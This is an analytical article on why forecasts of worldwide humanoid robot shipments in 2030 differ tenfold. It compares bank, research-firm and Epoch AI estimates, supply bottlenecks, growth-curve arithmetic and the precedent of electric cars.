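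McKinsey disagrees with Epoch AI about which parts will run short. It considers harmonic reducers and planetary roller screws the greater risks, and thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale because other industries already use them widely. Both can be right because Denain and Rivière measure how much suppliers make now, while McKinsey judges how easily they can make more. McKinsey also warns about the magnets in robots' motors. China processes about 90% of the world's supply, and Musk has said that shortages affected Optimus production.

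According to McKinsey, suppliers hesitate to build new lines while volumes are low, which helps keep robots expensive. Chinese suppliers seem less hesitant. When Goldman Sachs analysts visited some of them in November 2025, the companies were planning capacity for 100,000 to one million robots a year without large confirmed orders, according to wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs surveyed Sanhua and other 'Chinese robotics supply chains'*. If those plans go ahead, the capacity to make parts may be in place before demand takes off.

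### Three years after a breakthrough

Based on these limits, Denain and Rivière expect that if demand surges at the end of 2027, makers and suppliers will spend much of 2028 building capacity. That would leave about two years of rapid production before the end of 2030.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their assessment | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | Roughly the growth in reducers already expected |
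| 5 to 10 million | Plausible | Rapid expansion of reducers and several rounds of new factories on schedule |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Even more reducers, and probably simple hands |

These are yearly rates at the end of 2030, so shipments during the year would be lower. If output tripled during 2030, the year's total would be about 60% of the final rate. The "clearly achievable" range would then mean 0.9 to 1.8 million robots shipped in 2030, which includes Bank of America's 1.2 million.

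Reducer output should quadruple even without a breakthrough, so parts supply alone does not rule out any of the main bank forecasts, as long as most robots have simple hands. If every robot had 50 actuators in its hands, supply would already fall slightly short of Goldman's 890,000 robots unless suppliers expanded faster.

### Converting the world's car factories

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a far higher number in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He argued that car factories could be making about a billion robots a year within five years if robots could replace human workers. He expected that much demand because a robot that costs $10,000 and works around the clock for three years would cost less than $1 an hour to run.

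He based the estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kg each they weigh 135 billion kg. If a robot weighs 80 kg and converted factories are half as efficient, they could make

0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million

robots a year. The weakness of this method is that a robot's weight says little about the work needed to build it. By floor space, using the densities in Epoch AI's report, the factories that make 90 million cars could make only about 80 million humanoids, a tenth as many. Even that would require the world to stop making cars.

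Parts are an even greater obstacle. Making a billion humanoids a year with 22 reducers each would require 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times current output. Shipments would also have to grow sevenfold every year for five years, starting from 54,000, while the fastest wartime multiplier in Epoch AI's table was 4.65. Todd presented his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate and acknowledged that a particular part could become the bottleneck. He calculated that without car factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of doubling every year.

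One reader replied that factory space is rarely the limit. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread over a region, and can stop when a storm or a shortage of memory chips interrupts one delivery. The reader added that robots need finer mechanisms than cars, and that each one needs testing and calibration. The reader thought going from laboratory models to mass production would take 20 years.

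The point about suppliers is convincing, and Tesla's difficulty in getting good parts for a few hundred robots a week supports it. The 20-year figure is harder to defend. Makers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, while the reader described such machines as hand-built in laboratories.

### Lee's ten to twenty years

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, expects slow growth for a different reason. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, he estimated that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. The prototype he means is a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, which nobody has built.

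Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he doubts that anyone can predict when robots will become reliable and cheap to repair. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, few companies will want it at any price. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but they are still uncommon, which he attributes partly to repairs, human labour and low profits.

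Lee's timetable is less pessimistic than it sounds. If shipments doubled every year from 54,000 in 2026, total shipments would reach 100 million robots by 2036 and a billion by 2040. Reaching a total of 100 million in 20 years would take growth of only about 36% a year. He therefore mainly disagrees with the starting point of Epoch AI's scenario. Denain and Rivière assume that a robot worth buying in the millions exists by the end of 2027, while Lee thinks the hardware is far from good enough.

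Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle. If so, a breakthrough in AI could make the robots companies are already building much more useful, and production would not have to wait for a new design. Current robots partly support both sides. Better training has made Figure's robots far more successful in unfamiliar homes, but Optimus's hands still break easily.

### Robots building robots

Production could speed up further if robots built the factories, machines and parts for more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how quickly the number of robots could double if they did all the physical work and advanced AI directed them.

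One of its estimates starts from the time a robot needs to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to build, the doubling time is

T = $100,000 / $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years

or about five months. But somebody also has to build new factories, and finishing them within weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about a year or less.

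Forethought's other estimate is based on the value of factories and machines. American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice their annual output, so they would need roughly two years to reproduce their own capital. Working around the clock under better management could shorten this to about a year.

Both calculations assume robots that can do every physical task as well as people, so neither applies to the robots on sale now. Even if such robots arrived by 2028, they would probably add little to output by 2030. Humanoid shipments are already doubling about every seven months. Denain and Rivière think building and running factories for ten million robots a year would take 80,000 to 160,000 people, and that many workers would not be hard to find. Robot labour would matter more in the 2030s, when makers might otherwise run short of workers.

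## Why the forecasts differ by a factor of ten

Forecasts of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2030 range from about 100,000 to 1.2 million. Over four years, modest differences in yearly growth can produce a gap that large, and shipments so far can't show which growth rate is right. Forecasters also count different types of robots and disagree about when robots will be good enough to replace workers.

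UBS's forecast is at the bottom of the range. In July 2025 it forecast demand of 86 million robots a year by 2050, after 25 years of growth averaging 40% a year, according to Yicai Global's *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says*. At that growth rate, demand in 2030 would be 86 million / 1.4^20, or about 103,000 robots. Shipments would then total about 1.9 million by 2035, which fits UBS's forecast of two million robots at work within a decade.

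### The forecasts side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that can't be compared directly with yearly world shipments of all humanoids. Implied figures come from growth rates, revenue or market prices. The multiplier is the average from 2026 to 2030, for forecasts that give both years.

| Forecaster | Date | Region | What it counts | 2026 | 2030 | Annual multiplier | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
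| Epoch AI | April 2026 | World | Yearly production rate at the end of 2030 | – | 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable"* | – | Yes |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | World | All household robots sold before 2031 | – | 3.47 million* | – | No |
| Unitree's share price | December 2026 | World | Shipments, if Unitree has a quarter of the market | – | 200,000 to 4 million (implied)* | – | No |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | World | Shipments | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 1.91 | No |
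| Roland Berger | 2026 | World | Robots in its baseline | – | 1 million | – | No |
| Goldman Sachs, new | August 2026 | World | Shipments | 75,000 | 890,000 | 1.86 | No |
| Deutsche Bank | June 2026 | World | Shipments | nearly 50,000 | about 700,000 | 1.93 | No |
| Omdia | December 2026 | World | Shipments | – | 545,000 (implied) | – | No |
| IDC | April 2026 | World | Shipments, including wheeled humanoids | – | over 510,000 | – | No |
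| SAG | August 2026 | World | Shipments | nearly 60,000 | 500,000 | 1.70 | No |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | China | Sales to outside customers | 50,000 | 446,000* | 1.73 | No |
| Manifold | 2025 | World | Robots built with legs and usable hands | – | 430,000 (implied)* | – | No |
| GGII | April 2025 | World | Sales | – | nearly 340,000 | – | No |
| Goldman Sachs, old | until August 2026 | World | Shipments | 51,000 | 256,000 | 1.50 | No |
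| Berg Insight | September 2026 | World | Shipments | – | 188,000 (implied) | – | No |
| ABI Research | July 2025 | World | Shipments | – | 172,000 (implied) | – | No |
| UBS | July 2025 | World | Yearly demand | – | 103,000 (implied) | – | No |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | World | Robots for real-world work | – | 37,000, or roughly 100,000 for all uses (implied)* | – | No |

### Starting point and growth

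A forecast for 2030 combines a number for 2026 with four years of growth:

N(2030) = N(2026) × m^4

where m is the average annual multiplier. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to work out how much of a gap comes from each part:

ln N(2030) = ln N(2026) + 4 ln m

In August, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for 2030 shipments from 256,000 to 890,000, a factor of 3.48. It raised its 2026 figure from 51,000 to 75,000, a factor of 1.47, so the growth multiple it expects from 2026 to 2030 rose by a factor of 2.36. On a log scale, the higher starting point accounts for about 31% of the revision (ln 1.47 / ln 3.48) and faster growth for the other 69%.

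Forecasts from different banks can differ mainly because they start from different figures. Bank of America's forecast for 2030 is 35% higher than Goldman's new forecast, and about 61% of that gap on a log scale comes from Bank of America's higher figure for 2026. Both starting figures now look too high, since makers are likely to ship about 54,000 robots this year. The next table applies each forecaster's growth rate to that number instead.

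| | Published 2030 forecast | Same growth from 54,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | about 700,000 | 760,000 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million | 720,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, new | 890,000 | 640,000 |
| SAG | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, old | 256,000 | 270,000 |

If the three banks' current forecasts are adjusted to begin from the same starting figure, the highest is only 1.2 times the lowest, so the banks nearly agree about growth. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because their analysts read the same industry news and one another's forecasts. An analyst whose starting figure was too high could also keep the 2030 forecast and assume faster growth instead of lowering it.

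If two forecasters agree on 2026 but differ by a factor of ten on 2030, their annual multipliers differ by only

10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78

Shipments of 54,000 robots would reach 100,000 in 2030 if they grew 17% a year, and a million if they grew 107% a year. Either rate would be a sharp slowdown from 2026, when shipments are likely to rise to 3.4 times Counterpoint's count for 2025.

UBS forecast 30,000 shipments for 2026, but the likely total is 1.8 times that. The same error repeated each year for four years would compound to a factor of more than ten. UBS's analyst warned that 30,000 was conservative by market standards and could prove too low, according to Yicai Global's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry*.

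### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Sales of a new product often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as most likely buyers come to own one. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here N(t) is the number of robots shipped in year t, K is the ceiling, r sets how fast shipments grow at first, and t0 is the year in which they reach half the ceiling. Long before t0, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula becomes almost the same as

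N(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0))

This is ordinary exponential growth. Forecasters can estimate r from early shipments, because r determines how much shipments rise each year, but they can't estimate the ceiling K, because a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later can produce the same early numbers. The growth rate at any point is r(1 − N/K), so when shipments are at 5% of the ceiling, growth is only 5% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

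The three curves below all pass through 16,000 robots in 2025 and 54,000 in 2026.

| Ceiling (K) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 a year | 4,000 | 16,000 | 54,000 | 122,000 | 198,000 |
| 1 million a year | 4,600 | 16,000 | 54,000 | 167,000 | 897,000 |
| 5 million a year | 4,700 | 16,000 | 54,000 | 179,000 | 3 million |

By 2030 the highest curve is 15 times the lowest, although both fit the last two years perfectly. The curves differ slightly in 2024, but counts for that year are too poor to help choose between them. Interact Analysis put 2024 production at fewer than 2,000 robots, well below all three curves.

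Another year of data would help only a little. Shipments of 120,000 in 2027 would suggest a low ceiling, at least for the present kinds of buyer. But the curves with ceilings of one million and five million differ by just 7% in 2027, a gap that would be hard to detect given that the main trackers' counts for 2025 differed by 43%.

### Two groups of buyers

Using a single curve also assumes that everyone buys robots for similar reasons. Interact Analysis instead expects growth in research, entertainment and data collection to slow while robots bought to do work come to dominate the market.

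A simplified example shows how this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that annual shipments of robots for research, shows, data collection and similar uses follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 150,000. These uses account for 44,000 of the 54,000 robots shipped in 2026, and the other 10,000 go to factories and warehouses for labour. Purchases for labour grow by 30% a year while customers run trials, then triple every year once robots are useful enough to replace workers. The ceiling and the labour growth rates are illustrative assumptions.

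| Robots shipped | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, shows and similar uses | 44,000 | 95,000 | 132,000 | 145,000 | 149,000 |
| Labour, if robots are useful from 2028 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 39,000 | 117,000 | 351,000 |
| Total | 54,000 | 108,000 | 171,000 | 262,000 | 500,000 |
| Labour, if robots are not useful by 2030 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 17,000 | 22,000 | 29,000 |
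| Total | 54,000 | 108,000 | 149,000 | 167,000 | 177,000 |

The two totals are identical until 2027 and differ by a factor of 2.8 in 2030. Even in the more successful case, growth slows from 100% in 2027 to 58% in 2028. Purchases for labour triple that year, but an analyst who looked only at the total could conclude that the market was becoming saturated.

Denain and Rivière report that makers of industrial robot arms were already producing close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. Output then stayed level for a long time, until the growth of Chinese manufacturing drove a second rise in the 2010s. A forecast made during the flat period from past sales alone would have missed that rise. Sales of humanoids could likewise stay flat for several years before factories begin to buy them in large numbers.

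Forecasters can also predict the volume correctly but get the buyers wrong. Counterpoint Research predicted that total installations would exceed 100,000 by 2027, and makers would pass that number before the middle of that year at the latest quarterly pace. But the firm also predicted that factories and warehouses would take 72% of 2027's robots, which would require their share to quadruple from its level in early 2026.

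Some new buyers, such as shops and theme parks, don't fit clearly into either group. A robot that fetches medicine in a pharmacy replaces some labour, while one that greets visitors may only attract attention. If shops keep the robots that replace labour after the novelty wears off, demand for robots as workers may start outside factories, where most of the banks don't expect it.

### What forecasters count and assume

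#### Definitions

Forecasts can differ tenfold because they count different robots, even when the forecasters agree on the facts. By Interact Analysis's count, only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025 went to real-world work, so a forecast of working robots for that year would have been about a tenth as high as a forecast of all robots. The gap should shrink as a larger share of robots does useful work.

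Unlike Bank of America's figure, the Metaculus figure is a cumulative total and covers only household robots. Correcting for the number of years makes the forecasts look closer, but correcting for the type of robot moves them further apart again.

#### Conditional forecasts

Epoch AI's higher range of 5 to 10 million robots a year is about 6 to 11 times Goldman's forecast, but it applies only if demand surges at the end of 2027. To compare it with an ordinary forecast, somebody has to estimate the chance of that surge. If p is the chance, A is the number of robots shipped after a surge and B is the number without one, the average forecast is

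p × A + (1 − p) × B

Suppose makers would ship 300,000 robots in 2030 without a surge and 1.35 million with one. The higher figure is the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's "clearly achievable" rate. A 10% chance of a surge would then raise the average by 35%, to 405,000, but hardly change the median. Forecasters who agree about everything can therefore publish different numbers if one reports the average and another reports the most likely outcome.

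#### When robots become useful

In the two-group example, delaying useful robots from 2028 to 2029 cuts total shipments in 2030 from 500,000 to about 300,000. A delay to 2030 cuts them to about 215,000. The effect is large because each year of delay removes a year in which labour purchases would have tripled.

The forecasters' dates for the turning point differ by about four years or more. Bank of America assumes that makers will solve most of the technical problems by about 2028. Yicai Global reports that Phyllis Wang, who covers industrial companies in China for UBS, thought the "electric vehicle moment", when makers have overcome the technical bottlenecks, might not come before 2030. Interact Analysis puts the turning point in 2032 or later.

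The dates matter even more for longer-range forecasts. UBS expected two million robots at work within a decade, while Goldman's current forecast implies about 17 million in use by the end of 2035. This eightfold gap is far larger than any disagreement over past shipments.

#### Regions

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 446,000 robots covers only China. The Next Web reports that the bank expects the world market to be worth $28 billion in 2030. It expects China to account for $15 billion of that, which leaves $13 billion for everywhere else. If robots elsewhere sold at the Chinese average of about $34,000, the world total would be roughly 830,000. If they cost $150,000, as Morgan Stanley expects in rich countries in 2028, the total would be about 530,000.

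The choice of region therefore changes Morgan Stanley's forecast by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. Its worldwide forecast falls between those of IDC and Goldman Sachs, and which of the two it is closer to depends on whether customers outside China can buy cheap Chinese robots.

#### The publishers' interests

Banks earn money when clients trade shares, and an exciting forecast gives clients a reason to trade. Goldman's August report included a list of companies that would benefit from the growth of robots, according to 龙. When Morgan Stanley raised its China forecast in June, it also raised its price target for the gearbox maker Leaderdrive by 72%, from 269 to 464 yuan, The Next Web reports. Research firms have a similar interest, since more companies will pay for reports on a market that looks important.

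These interests probably explain little of the tenfold gap. Before August, Goldman Sachs had the same reasons to be optimistic, but its forecast for 2030 was less than a third as high. For 2026, Bank of America and Goldman also forecast too many robots, while UBS and Morgan Stanley, in its first two attempts, forecast too few. If banks were simply exaggerating to attract business, nearly all their forecasts should have been too high.

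Forecasters' interests may have more influence on when they revise their forecasts. Banks tend to raise forecasts when investors are already excited, and the higher numbers then help to justify the excitement. Several forecasts that rise together are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

### Money can arrive before usefulness

The State of AI Report, which publishes predictions and later grades them, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters expected investors to wait for evidence of useful robots. Investors were instead paying for the chance that new AI models would make robots useful later.

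Figure AI raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier. At the time, its trial at BMW was still running with two robots. Bank of America put total investment in 2025 at $4.3 billion, Lichtenberg reports, and UBS's analyst cited a PitchBook figure of $5.2 billion.

State of AI concludes that a robotics forecast should specify whether it concerns technical ability, repeat deployment, the economics of each robot or investors' willingness to pay. Confusing these can make a forecast too low or too high. Omdia's 2024 forecast was too low because it tied shipments to industrial use. A forecast that now treats record investment as proof that robots are useful would be too high.

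Investment raises shipments for a while, because well-funded companies can build factories, cut prices and make robots to collect their own training data, but it can't make customers buy again. UBS's analyst considers repeat purchases the best measure of the industry's health, and State of AI's list of evidence to watch includes contract renewals, how many hours robots work and how often people have to step in. The Next Web mentions one survey of the market in which only a minority of buyers were satisfied with their robots. If that is typical, many of the buyers behind the growth of 2026 won't place a second order, and makers will have to keep finding new customers.

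### What happened with electric cars

Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid industry to repeat the growth of electric cars, CnTechPost reports. Early forecasts for electric cars can now be checked against actual sales, which began at about the same level as humanoid shipments. The International Energy Agency counted about 45,000 electric cars sold worldwide in 2011 and 550,000 in 2015, an average growth rate of 87% a year. At that rate, humanoid shipments would grow from 54,000 in 2026 to about 660,000 in 2030.

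Bank of America's forecast implies that shipments grow by a factor of 1.91 a year. Lichtenberg describes the forecast as steeper than the early electric car market, but it is barely steeper over the same four-year stage. The Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank forecasts also require growth close to that of electric cars, so their growth rates have a precedent.

Humanoid makers' capacity targets are the same kind of evidence as carmakers' production plans for electric cars in 2011, and forecasters should discount them at least as heavily. That year President Barack Obama set a goal of one million electric cars on American roads by 2015. The US Department of Energy supported the goal by adding up carmakers' production plans, which came to about 1.2 million vehicles. The Chevrolet Volt was supposed to supply more than 500,000 of them, but Americans had bought fewer than 100,000 Volts by the end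 of 2015. The country had about 400,000 electric cars in total at that point and didn't reach a million until 2018.

Later forecasts were instead too low. In 2015 OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expected 46 million electric cars on the world's roads by 2040. A year later it raised the figure to 266 million, a larger revision than Goldman's for humanoids. The world passed 46 million in 2024, 16 years early. OPEC's members had an interest in low forecasts, just as carmakers had an interest in high ones.

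Even the first electric cars did the job of an ordinary car, though with a shorter range and a higher price, so falling battery costs and government subsidies were enough to bring in more buyers. A humanoid that can't do a worker's job can't replace the worker, even if it gets cheaper. Forecasting similar growth for humanoids is therefore reasonable if they become useful by about 2028, and optimistic if they don't.
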